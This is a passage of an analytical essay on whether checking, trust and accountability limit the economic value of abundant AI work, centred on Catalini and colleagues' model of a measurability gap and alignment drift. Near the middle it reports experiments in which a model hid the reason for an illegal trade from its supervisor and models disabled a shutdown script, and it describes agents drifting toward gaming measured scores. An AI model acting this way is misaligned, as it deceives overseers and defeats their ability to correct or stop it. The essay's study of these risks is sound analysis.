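# The AGI paradox: whether verification, trust and accountability become the limits when intelligence is abundant

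## What the claim says, and what it means for a constraint to bind

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Some economists and safety researchers argue that as AI makes skilled work abundant, the capacity to check that work, agree on its use and hold someone answerable for it will become scarce. More intelligence would then not necessarily bring a proportional increase in work people can rely on. They therefore doubt that progress will speed up roughly in step with AI's ability to supply skilled thought, even though such thought has always been in short supply.

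The claim is a paradox only in the loose sense that it runs against expectation. Under this claim, better AI still brings more reliable work, but that gain doesn't keep pace with the gain in raw ability.

"AGI paradox" is not a standard label, and people have used it for other ideas. An essay titled *The AGI Paradox* argues that AGI may already exist by functional standards, but that a truly autonomous mind may be impossible because developers want systems that cannot refuse them. The argument about verification usually goes by other names. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "Measurability Gap" between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, uses the term "verification asymmetry" in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026).

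The idea comes from a remark that the economist Herbert Simon made in 1971. Simon reasoned that just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, a world rich in information is poor in attention, because information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. In his words, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage, and Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations*, a survey of how firms allocate attention, opens with it.

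Two of Simon's conclusions also apply to AI. The first is that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. Simon tried to show friends this by asking them to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The second is that a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An AI reviewer that answers a ten-line change with a four-page report does the opposite and gives people more to read.

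The modern claim goes further than Simon's, in that checking work can require more than attention. Someone can read a bridge design in an afternoon, but finding out whether the bridge will stand may take rare expertise, a physical test or twenty years of exposure to the weather.

### When a constraint binds

A constraint binds when the shortage of one input sets the result, so that more of any other input changes little. Take a software team that writes ten changes a day and reviews ten, and ships whatever it has reviewed. The team adopts AI and now writes a hundred changes a day, while its reviewers still manage ten. Ten reviewed changes ship, as before, and ninety join a queue. Writing two hundred would only lengthen the queue, whereas a second set of reviewers would double what ships. Review binds and writing does not. (The team does gain something, since it can pick the ten most useful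 changes out of a hundred, but picking takes attention too.)

Now suppose the manager lets the other ninety ship unread. Output rises tenfold. The reviewers work as fast as before, but they no longer limit output. Reliability is now the limit, because the team has checked only ten of the hundred changes its customers are running. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, describes real companies where people review AI-written code line by line, fall behind, and often ship the code anyway.

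Suppose, for illustration, that one change in ten contains a serious fault, that review finds and repairs every fault (real review does not), and that a sound change is worth one unit. The value of a day's work then depends on how much damage a fault does.

| The team's practice | Changes shipped per day | Serious faults shipped | Net value if a fault costs 5 | Net value if a fault costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
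| Writes 10, reviews 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Writes 100, ships only the 10 it reviews | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Writes 100, reviews 10, ships all | 100 | 9 | 46 | −89 |

"Checking is the binding constraint" can mean three things in this example, and they come apart.

The claim can mean that checking limits output, the number of changes a team ships. This is true only while the team refuses to ship unread work. Any team can remove the limit by changing that policy, and competitors may push it to do so.

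It can mean that checking binds on realised value, which is the worth of the shipped work minus the damage from its faults. Suppose a sound change is worth 1, a share *p* of changes are faulty, and each faulty change does damage *f*. One more unread change then adds (1 − *p*) − *pf* on average. That is a gain as long as *f* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 9 when one change in ten is faulty. So a team building a throwaway prototype, where a fault wastes a few minutes of someone's time, loses little by not checking. A team writing software for insulin pumps cannot add value by shipping more unread changes.

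It can also mean that checking binds on safe output, the most the team can ship while keeping harm under some ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is an average of one serious fault a day. Ten unreviewed changes contain one serious fault on average, so the team can ship ten reviewed changes and ten unreviewed ones. The other eighty have to wait, even when a fault does only 5 units of harm and shipping everything would produce more value.

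In the same example, a team might ship too much if others bear part of the loss. Suppose a fault causes a loss of 20, of which 5 falls on the team and 15 on its customers. The team counts a net value of 46 and ships everything, but the team and its customers together lose 89. Catalini and colleagues expect this pattern to spread as firms find unverified deployment "privately rational". They call verification the binding constraint on growth, but they also foresee an economy with "explosive nominal output" if nobody acts. Their claim is therefore about realised value and safety, so a boom in the quantity of AI work would not refute it.

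Better AI can loosen these limits. If the fault rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the ninety unread changes contain 0.9 faults on average, so all hundred can ship under the same ceiling. But it is hard to know that the rate has fallen. Reviewers must check about 300 randomly chosen changes in a row without finding a fault to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred is faulty. At ten checks a day, that takes thirty days, and the team may have switched to a new model by then.

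### Verification, trust, accountability, coordination, governance

Verification means finding out whether a piece of work, or the system that made it, does what was wanted. It includes both reviewing a change and sampling the system that writes the changes. Trust means relying on a system or a party without checking each thing it does. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a harm and bear its consequences. Coordination means that several parties settle on choices that fit together when the best choice for each depends on what the others choose. Governance is the set of rules, institutions and agreements that determine who may do what, and who checks.

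Writers on AI often don't distinguish between these words. Catalini and colleagues call the binding constraint verification bandwidth in their abstract and "the scarcity of trust" in their introduction. A design for a road bridge between two towns shows how different the five can be.

A retired engineer finds the unsigned drawings in an archive, recalculates every load as a hobby, and confirms that the design is sound. The design has now been verified, but only the engineer knows it. Neither town has heard of the engineer, and nobody would answer for a collapse.

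In another version, the towns hire a builder because the builder's last six bridges are still standing, and they check nothing themselves. This is trust, and it may be reasonable unless the new bridge is longer than those six.

Or suppose the towns distrust the builder but take the lowest bid, with a contract that makes the builder's firm explain and pay for any failure. The contract creates accountability, because the families of anyone killed will know whom to sue, but it doesn't correct any errors in the drawings.

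Coordination can also exist on its own, when both towns agree on the site, the width and how to split the bill for a design that no one has examined. It can also be the only thing missing, if a sound design backed by a solvent firm goes unbuilt for decades because the towns cannot agree on who pays.

A country's governance may include a strict bridge code and an inspectorate with the power to close roads, but no money to pay inspectors. Nobody then checks the bridge, even though it is clear under the rules who should.

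An AI that could recalculate every load in a second would do the retired engineer's part for almost nothing, but it would not help the towns with the bill. Whether cheap checking removes the limit on progress depends largely on which of the five was in short supply to begin with.

### How cheap capability is in late 2026

The claim matters little unless skilled work is becoming abundant. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and measured how often models succeeded at the same tasks.

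METR (2026) estimates that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time since then at about 3.6 months. The update also added much longer tasks to the set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

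The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same holds for the new tasks, an estimated horizon of 40 hours, a working week, could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Faisal points out that METR had to estimate most of the human times for those tasks.

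Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

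A model's time horizon is relevant to the price of work, though it doesn't measure it, because a task inside the horizon may need only computing time and someone to check the result, instead of a skilled person's day. A model working at the edge of its 50% horizon fails about half the time, so someone has to find out which results are wrong. An automatic test can do that for much of METR's suite, but most employers have no such test for most of the work they assign.

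AI looks weaker where success is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff judge the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

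The investor Ramez Naam tried to estimate that gap from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Faisal, Naam found that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. The exact multiples probably deserve little weight because they are one person's calculation, but the direction agrees with what METR and OpenAI found.

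So AI capability is now abundant mostly in work whose results a machine can check. This supports the claim, because it suggests that checkability already determines where AI is useful. It also weakens the claim a little, because the large volume of new work has arrived first in the places best equipped to check it.

There are four competing views of what happens next. Catalini and colleagues hold that human verification is the scarce input, and that value will go to the people and firms that can supply it. Economists who work with weak-link models of growth, in which the slowest necessary step limits the whole process, would count verification as one slow step among many. A more optimistic camp expects AI to do the checking as well as the work. Todd (2026) gives this view some support in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, arguing that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks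 that are hard to verify. The fourth view is that accountability cannot be automated, because however good the checks become, a person or an institution still has to bear the consequences when they fail.

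## The view that human verification is the scarce input

People have a fixed number of hours, which they can spend doing work, directing and checking machines, or practicing. Machine time has no such limit, because owners can buy more computers. If machine work is worth little until a person has checked it, there will eventually be more of it than people have time to check. Catalini and colleagues turned this reasoning into a mathematical model, which is the most developed version of the claim that human verification is the scarce input. The model is small enough to work through by hand, and doing so helps show which conclusions come from the argument and which come from the choice of equations.

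### Two costs and four kinds of task

The model deals in tasks, since most jobs mix work that AI does well with work that it does badly. Catalini and colleagues arrange all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, with the hardest to automate at 1. The cost of automating task i is

c_A(i) = i / K_C

K_C stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that makes it useful, so doubling K_C halves the cost of automating every task. Employers automate a task once this cost falls below w, the wage they would pay a person to do it. The cost of verifying the same task is

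c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here t_fb is feedback latency, the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work was right. A programmer learns in milliseconds whether code compiles, while an investor in a new company may wait ten years to learn whether the investment was sound. S_nm is the checker's experience, which shortens the effective wait because a veteran can often see where a plan will fail before it does. A task is affordable to verify if c_H is below B, the most that anyone will pay for the check.

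An engineer who spends an afternoon on the drawings for a bridge doesn't bill for the twenty years the bridge stands, but stays answerable for the design all that time. Catalini and colleagues count the price of that long exposure as part of the cost to verify, so their "verification" includes a good deal of accountability.

The two thresholds divide tasks into four zones. The zone names in the table are theirs, and the examples are illustrations.

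| | Affordable to verify (c_H < B) | Too costly to verify (c_H ≥ B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate (c_A < w)** | Safe Industrial Zone: code that a good set of tests covers | Runaway Risk Zone: a five-year company strategy |
| **Costly to automate (c_A ≥ w)** | Artisan Zone: mending a dripping tap | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing which young company to fund |

Catalini and colleagues judge whether a task can be automated by whether anyone can measure how well it was done, whereas older research looked at whether the task was routine. They expect high-status work to be automated as readily as clerical work once its results become measurable. Wu (2026) sums this up as "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized" in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a California state senator's town hall.

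People can safely use a machine's answer without understanding how the machine reached it, if they can check the answer. A mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how an AI system found it, and a laboratory can test a predicted protein structure. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification. Their examples of the opposite, shaky verification, include the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before 2008 and the drug thalidomide. In both cases, people could make the product years before they could tell what it would do.

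### The gap and the leak in numbers

Let m_A be the share of tasks that are cheap to automate and m_H the share that people can afford to verify. The measurability gap is Δm = m_A − m_H. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

Suppose the wage is 1, the verification budget is 0.4, experience is 1, and t_fb(i) = i, so that tasks that are harder to automate take longer to show their results. People can then verify tasks up to 0.4 on the line. With K_C at 0.5, agents are cheaper than people on half of all tasks, so the gap is 0.1. If K_C rises to 2, agents are cheaper on every task, but people can still verify only 40% of them, so the gap grows to 0.6.

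The gap matters in the model because of what it does to alignment, the degree to which agents do what people want. Catalini and colleagues write this as τ, which runs from 0 to 1, and they treat it as something that needs constant upkeep:

change in τ = (1 − τ) · T_nm − τ · η · Δm

T_nm is the human time that goes into directing and checking agents, and η is how quickly agents drift when nobody corrects them. (A negative gap counts as zero.) Developers train agents on what they can measure, so where no person checks, agents get better at scoring well and may get worse at the thing the score was meant to track. Upkeep and drift balance at

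τ* = T_nm / (T_nm + ηΔm)

With T_nm at 0.1 and η at 1, τ* falls from 0.50 to 0.14 as the gap widens from 0.1 to 0.6.

The last step is the harm, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Trojan Horse" externality:

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v) L_a

L_a is the amount of agent labour in use. The leak, X_A, is the part of that labour that nobody has verified and that isn't doing what people wanted. It uses resources and produces things that pass automated tests, so it looks like output until the faults show. If L_a equals K_C, the leak rises from 0.05 to about 1.03.

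These figures make sense only if s_v is a share of deployed work, which is 0.4 out of 0.5, or 0.8. Catalini and colleagues instead define it as a share of all tasks, which gives 0.4 when K_C is 0.5. Then 1 − s_v is 0.6, which counts the half of all tasks that no agent performs as unverified agent work and gives a leak of 0.15. They switch to the share of deployed work when they come to the leak, but elsewhere they rely on the original definition, for example when they say that s_v can never exceed m_H. That limit does not hold if s_v is a share of deployed work, since 0.8 is more than 0.4.

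The two readings of s_v also give different results when AI improves. More computing power cannot lower s_v as a share of all tasks, which stays at 0.4 in this example, but s_v as a share of deployed work halves. The warning that the verifiable share shrinks as AI improves therefore holds only on the second reading, unless human experience also declines.

The gap can be misleading because it is the difference between two totals, which may not cover the same tasks. Suppose the easiest tasks to automate were the slowest to show their results, so that t_fb(i) = 1 − i. With K_C at 0.5, the gap would still be 0.1, but people could not afford to verify any of the work agents were doing. More computing power would then raise the verified share of deployed work from 0 to 0.4. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and name the size of the Runaway Risk Zone as the better measure of danger. METR's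 tests indicate that AI is strongest where a machine can score the result, which suggests that the first version of the example is closer to reality. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof that is very hard to find can be quick to check.

The next table adds three variations, each of which changes one thing after computing power has risen to 2.

| Case | Gap | Alignment τ* | Verified agent labour | Leak |
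|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_C = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| K_C = 2 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 1.03 |
| K_C = 2, twice the human oversight time | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| K_C = 2, results appear twice as fast | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| K_C = 2, half the human experience | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.4 | 1.42 |

In this example, doubling the hours people spend on oversight barely reduces the leak, but halving the time results take to appear cuts it by about three quarters. This is because oversight hours affect only alignment in the model, while faster feedback also makes more tasks affordable to verify. The result is a little surprising, since the model's central claim is that human hours are scarce.

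### Why checking could become more expensive

So far the example has held human experience fixed. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation wears it away, because people learn to check work by first doing it. Their law for experience is

change in S_nm = T_m + T_sim − d · S_nm

T_m is the time people spend on measurable work, which AI takes over first. T_sim is the time they spend on deliberate practice in simulations, and d is the rate at which experience is lost as skills fade or people retire. Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d. If people spend 0.2 of their time on measurable work and none on practice, and d is also 0.2, experience settles at 1. If AI then takes over all the measurable work and people still don't practice, experience falls towards zero. It stays at 1 if they spend 0.2 of their time on practice, and settles at 0.5 if they spend 0.1, which is the last row of the table.

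Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, and Murray mentions early signs of it in the employment of younger workers. The main remedy Catalini and colleagues propose is simulated practice. In the full version of the law, they discount it because it is less realistic than work, and they also make it depend on formal education. They acknowledge that if someone can simulate a task perfectly, a machine can learn the task from the same simulation. Simulated practice can therefore bring people up to the edge of what is known, but not beyond it.

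Experts who check AI work make their own work easier to automate. When a lawyer corrects a contract that an AI system drafted, the correction becomes training data for the next system. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. Lawyers as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but any one lawyer who refuses loses the fee to another who agrees. The checking that keeps today's agents aligned therefore also expands what later agents can do, which may widen the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify.

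Catalini and colleagues suggest that experts' wages may rise faster than their experience. If doubling a reviewer's experience halves the time a check takes but quadruples the reviewer's wage, the check costs twice as much. That would explain why a firm might leave its most difficult work unchecked, but it would also reverse the Missing Junior Loop, because a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. The conflict probably arises because S_nm stands for both how much one expert knows and how much expertise society has. Training more experts should lower the premium each can charge, but the core model leaves out this effect because it takes wages as given.

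Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep hiring expert reviewers and to use them where a failure costs the firm a lot, as in medicine, finance or defence. Elsewhere firms would check samples or rely on automated tests. The best reviewers might end up in a few large firms with enough capital to guarantee results, which would leave everyone else with AI work that nobody guarantees.

### Ways to supply more verification

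Several remedies follow from the equations. Governments can raise B, the amount firms are willing to spend on checking, by making them bear more of the cost of failures. Schools and employers can pay for practice. Engineers can build monitoring tools that show sooner what an agent did and where it went wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to spend too little on such tools if left alone, because a firm's competitors also benefit by copying its methods and learning from the failures it finds.

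Catalini and colleagues make a related case for AI models whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers can test such models without relying on the developer's word, and users in many countries and industries will find faults that a single company's safety team would miss. Open release also gives people more freedom to misuse a model. Catalini and colleagues judge that the benefits probably outweigh this risk because most users act in good faith. That reason is weak where a single misuse could do enormous harm, and they themselves call the balance an empirical question.

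They emphasize cryptographic provenance, meaning digital signatures and tamper-evident logs that record which model did a piece of work, what tools and data it used, and who approved it. They call cryptographic systems and cryptocurrencies the "lowest-friction way" to make such records machine-readable and transferable between parties.

According to Murray, Catalini founded the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab, co-founded the payments company Lightspark and co-created Diem, the digital currency project formerly known as Libra. The cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto published *AI just gave you superpowers*, an interview about the paper. These ties to the field are a reason to examine the recommendation separately from the rest of the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

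The recommendation is sound but limited. Provenance records can reduce the work of finding out where something came from. A signature can show which AI system designed a bridge and which engineer approved the design, but not whether the bridge will stand, which usually takes more work to establish. Signed logs also don't need a cryptocurrency, though the case for one is stronger where AI agents trade with each other, since the system that settles their payments could also carry the records.

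### Does the checker have to be human?

The paper's formula for the cost to verify includes a wage, a waiting time and a stock of human experience, but not computing power. The paper's first proposition, that AI's reach grows with computing power while people's capacity to verify does not, follows almost directly from this formula. MIT Sloan's announcement of the paper contrasts the "nosediving cost of automation" with a "stubborn plateau", but the model assumes the plateau and so cannot count as evidence for it.

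Catalini and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a machine can check whatever people can turn into a measurement, and that human checking covers the rest. Once a check becomes measurable, as with an automated software test, they count it as execution rather than human verification. No example of automated checking can therefore count against their claim. But if human verification means whatever machines can't yet check, the claim that machines can't do it is true by definition. The definition leaves open the questions that matter, which are how large that remainder is and how fast it shrinks.

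They do consider AI checkers in a separate formula, in which firms use whichever kind of check is cheaper:

c_H* = min( w · t_fb(i) / S_nm , ξ / K_C )

Here ξ, the amount of computing a check requires, is set to 0.5. When K_C is 0.5, an AI check costs 1, well over the budget of 0.4. When K_C rises to 2, the check costs 0.25, so every task can be verified within the budget. The measured gap falls to zero, τ* rises to 1 and the leak disappears. In the earlier example, the same growth in computing power produced a leak of 1.03.

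The case for human scarcity therefore depends on correlated error, which is why Catalini and colleagues distrust this result. An AI checker will tend to miss the mistakes of an AI built like it, and firms will feel safer than they are. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a penalty, κ_corr, which multiplies the rate of drift when AI does the checking. They assume it is much greater than 1 but don't estimate it. Other researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, but Catalini and colleagues don't use such measurements to set κ_corr.

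As indirect support, they cite research showing that models deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on other models' output. *Theory Slop*, a critical blog post whose author drafted it with AI assistance, objects that learning from AI output and judging it are different tasks, so failure in one needn't imply failure in the other. The objection seems right, since a model might be a poor source of training data and still be good at spotting wrong answers.

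The algebra also has a problem, because the penalty multiplies η, which multiplies the gap. If AI checks have closed the gap, the product is zero however large the penalty is. To have any effect, the penalty must apply to the gap that human checkers alone would leave, which is 0.6 in the example. A penalty of 10 then reduces τ* from 0.14 to about 0.02. But 0.14 is the level with no AI checks, so on this reading adding an AI checker is worse than not having one. That could happen if managers, reassured by AI review, stopped checking or deployed far more agents. Otherwise, even an AI checker that catches only one fault in ten is better than none.

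In another respect, the AI formula understates the cost of verification, because it leaves out feedback latency. By this formula, an AI system could verify a ten-year investment as cheaply as a line of code. It might predict the outcome better than a person, but it can't observe the outcome any sooner. The formula also omits the cost of remaining answerable, which is part of the human cost. Slow feedback is therefore a better reason than human hours to think that verification will stay scarce. But it would limit AI checkers too, so the scarce input would be evidence about results, whether a person or an AI examines it.

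People would keep an advantage on slow tasks only if their experience lets them anticipate results better than machines can. Catalini doesn't expect that to last, and estimates in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, a 2026 interview, that machines will match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in "less than a decade". Catalini proposes that people extend their abilities, first with better tools and simulated practice and eventually with brain-computer interfaces. Even on this account, the scarcity of unaided human checkers is temporary, though the transition will perhaps be long and dangerous.

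*Theory Slop* argues that Catalini and colleagues' position is inconsistent. Checking work is itself cognitive work. If AGI has the judgment they expect and can do nearly all cognitive work, it should be able to check its own work without people.

The best reply is that the ability to check work doesn't make a checker trustworthy. No sensible firm lets accountants audit the books they keep, however clever they are. Catalini and colleagues make a similar point when they describe AI as a problem of delegation. They cite experiments in which models failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. In some, a model made an illegal trade and hid the reason from its supervisor, and in others, models disabled a shutdown script to finish their assigned work.

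The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the checker must be a person. The firm with the clever accountant hires another accountant to check the work, preferably an equally clever one from outside. By the same logic, people could check an AI system with another from a different developer, trained on different data and for a different purpose. Whether the second system is independent enough depends, again, on how correlated the two systems' errors are.

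Catalini gives Farsight a different answer, that people "will not become redundant" even after AGI, because humans and machines will have different strengths and can gain from trading with each other. That may be true, but it is a reason to expect people to have useful work whether or not they do any checking.

### A flood of unchecked work, and how much harm it does

Verification does not bring the economy to a halt in this model. Catalini and colleagues combine human steering and checking, L_nm, with measurable work, L_m, to give effective labour:

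L_E = L_nm^(1−α) · L_m^α

L_m includes both human work and verified agent work. With α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in L_m makes effective labour ten times larger, even if human steering doesn't grow. In the table, verified agent labour also doubles when computing power quadruples. Human oversight therefore slows growth but doesn't cap it, so verification doesn't quite bind in the sense defined earlier.

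The formula is also somewhat at odds with the idea that value will move to people who can verify. If each input earns what its last unit adds, steering and checking always receive the share 1 − α of what effective labour earns, however abundant machine work becomes. Each hour of expert checking becomes more valuable as output rises, but checking as a whole doesn't receive a larger share. Catalini and colleagues argue separately that this share will grow because buyers will pay more for guaranteed results.

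The model does predict a great deal of unverified AI work, since firms, like the software team described earlier, don't bear the whole loss from its faults. Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to countries. A government that cares mainly about staying ahead of a rival falls behind if it slows down to make its AI safer, so both may settle for less safety than either would choose if it could rely on the other to do the same.

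How much harm this does depends on an assumption about unverified work. In the model's equations, only verified agent labour adds to output. Unverified labour adds nothing if it is aligned, and each misaligned unit destroys one unit of output. The correct changes that the software team shipped unread would therefore add nothing. Shipping unread work could benefit that team if faults did little enough damage, but it can never raise output in the model, so the conclusion that unverified work makes society poorer follows directly from the assumption.

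The harm may also stay hidden for less time than the model implies. Catalini and colleagues point to Zillow, a property company whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. Measured success did hide a loss there, but houses sell within months, so the losses surfaced quickly, and they fell largely on Zillow itself. The model is more worrying for work whose faults take years to appear or harm other people. Catalini and colleagues also cite the 2010 Flash Crash in US share prices and the 2021 failure of the Texas power grid. By their own description, the main problem in Texas was a market that paid for cheap power and not for resilience, which has little to do with whether people could check a machine's work.

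Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of the model's quantities from data, including the verification budget, the rate of drift, the correlation penalty and the cost of an AI check. Time has no units either. If people stopped overseeing agents altogether with the gap at 0.6, alignment would halve in about 1.2 units of time, but the model doesn't specify whether a unit is a month or a generation. The results can therefore show the direction of effects under the stated assumptions, but they can't forecast when verification will become the main limit or how costly that will be.

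Clark praised the paper's ideas in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, but suspected that AI had written parts of the paper. Clark also thought the theory seemed "included for the performance of theory", and *Theory Slop* takes its title from that comment. The equations show exactly where the argument needs AI checkers to fail, but they add little support to the verbal argument.

Two other criticisms in *Theory Slop* are weaker. The first is that Catalini and colleagues take their central mechanism from the economist Michael Kremer without crediting him. Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory describes production in which a single failure ruins the whole product. Whether or not they should have credited him, their core equations add up verified labour across tasks, so a failure in one task leaves the rest intact. The second criticism is that professional licensing already makes careless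 use of AI ruinous for lawyers, doctors and engineers. Catalini and colleagues agree that firms will pay for checks where failures are expensive, but they worry about all the work that no licensed professional has to sign.

### Judgment as the scarce input

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) also expect people to remain valuable as AI improves, but more for their judgment than for their ability to check its work.

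In the first part of their model, a worker improves a product one step at a time. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and the process ends the first time the worker sees none. Agrawal and colleagues call the ability to spot improvements opportunity judgment. If each improvement brings a net gain of M, the whole process is worth γM/(1 − γ) on average, which is M for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 9M for one with γ = 0.9. A tool that raises M from 1 to 2 therefore adds 1 to the value of the first worker's efforts and 9 to the second's. The tool makes opportunity judgment more valuable, while skill at implementation matters less because the tool does more of that work.

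They also describe payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do once the facts are clear. An AI system that improves a diagnosis is more useful to a doctor who knows how to treat the disease. Better tools usually make this judgment more valuable, but not always, because people put in less effort of their own when a tool does more.

Full automation is at a disadvantage in their model because someone must build the judgment into the machine before the task begins. Suppose the machine is 90% as likely to spot each opportunity as a person whose γ is 0.9, and each round's gains count for 5% less than those of the round before. A missed opportunity ends the process, so all later improvements are lost too. If each improvement is worth the same to both, the machine achieves about 57% of the person's value. To match the person, it has to gain almost 1.8 times as much from each improvement, by working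 more cheaply or more reliably.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because better tools make people with good judgment more productive, and full automation would have to outperform those people. They point out that cash machines led banks to employ more people, and that AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching.

The conclusion holds only if a better tool helps the person who uses it without also improving the fully automated alternative. This was largely true of computer-aided design, but it is less true of AI agents, because an improvement in a model usually helps both. An agent that finishes a week-long software task, for example, has probably had to notice that one approach was failing and try another. Catalini and colleagues make a version of this objection, arguing that the human advantage in flexibility shrinks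 whenever people find a way to measure what an expert does. Catalini is blunter with Farsight, calling appeals to taste and judgment "mostly cope".

Yet Catalini also names three areas that cannot be measured: frontier research, work that depends on social agreement such as politics, and deciding what is worth doing. The first and last look much like opportunity judgment. The two sides seem to agree on much of what people will do best but disagree about how long that will last and whether firms will pay for it. Agrawal and colleagues expect firms to keep skilled people alongside their tools because the combination is worth more. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to remove people from the process because checking costs too much, even where the results are worse.

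Catalini and colleagues also argue that the hours people have limit how much work they can judge. A manager who can recognise good work may have no trouble judging what one agent produces but be unable to keep up with a hundred agents working at once, even though each piece of work is no harder to judge.

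## The view that verification is one slow step among many

Many economists who study growth expect several kinds of limits to remain when intelligence is abundant, and they don't treat verification as special. A manager with a hundred AI agents may not have time to check all their work, but may also be waiting for a power connection, a building permit or the results of a drug trial. Customers may need years to learn to use what the agents make. These economists call each limit a weak link because it can hold back the whole process.

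### Steps whose qualities multiply

The idea goes back to Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer gives each task a quality q, the share of the product's value that survives when a worker performs it, and multiplies the qualities together:

expected output = k^a · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · nB

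Here k is capital, a determines how much capital adds to output, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly with one unit of capital. If ten tasks each have a quality of 0.9, the product keeps only 35% of its full value. Perfecting one of them raises that to 39%. But if the other nine are perfect, perfecting the last raises it from 90% to 100%, so improving a task is worth more when the other tasks are done better. Two mediocre workers can't replace a good one, so adding people to a task doesn't make up for low quality.

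Verification looks like any other way to raise q. A reviewer who repairs half the mistakes at one step raises its quality from 0.9 to 0.95, as does a worker who makes half as many mistakes. The one difference, in verification's favour, is that a single inspection at the end can cover all ten steps. If the inspector finds and repairs half the mistakes from each step, the product keeps 60% of its value, far more than it would if any one step were made perfect.

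In a variant of the model, workers perform the steps in order and discard faulty pieces before doing more work on them. Kremer shows that firms then assign their best workers to the last steps, where a mistake destroys the most value. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the same multiplication to AI and add a worker with a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest, so comparing worker and machine one task at a time can't predict how automation will affect the output. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and that a task's quality after h hours is 1 − 0.4/h. Each task reaches 0.8, and the output keeps 41% of its full value. If a machine does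 one task at a quality of 0.7, the worker has enough time to raise the other three to 0.85, and the output rises to 43%. If the machine takes a second, identical task, the output falls to 40%.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of how many jobs AI threatens overstate the danger, and that pay can rise under partial automation because the remaining tasks matter more. Their mechanism also somewhat relieves the shortage of checkers. In the software team that writes a hundred changes a day and reviews ten, AI has freed the programmers who used to write the code. If they can review another ten a day, the team ships twenty checked changes, but the other eighty still go unreviewed and the team can make this gain only once.

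Firms may also give up checks that people do well. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, some of which AI performs in unbroken chains. They find that a firm may do best by giving AI a step in the middle of a chain even when people do that step better. Consistent with this, AI in their data is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. A firm therefore has a clear reason to remove a human check halfway through a chain.

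### What unlimited output of some tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the weak-link idea to a whole economy. Leaving out some detail, they write total output as

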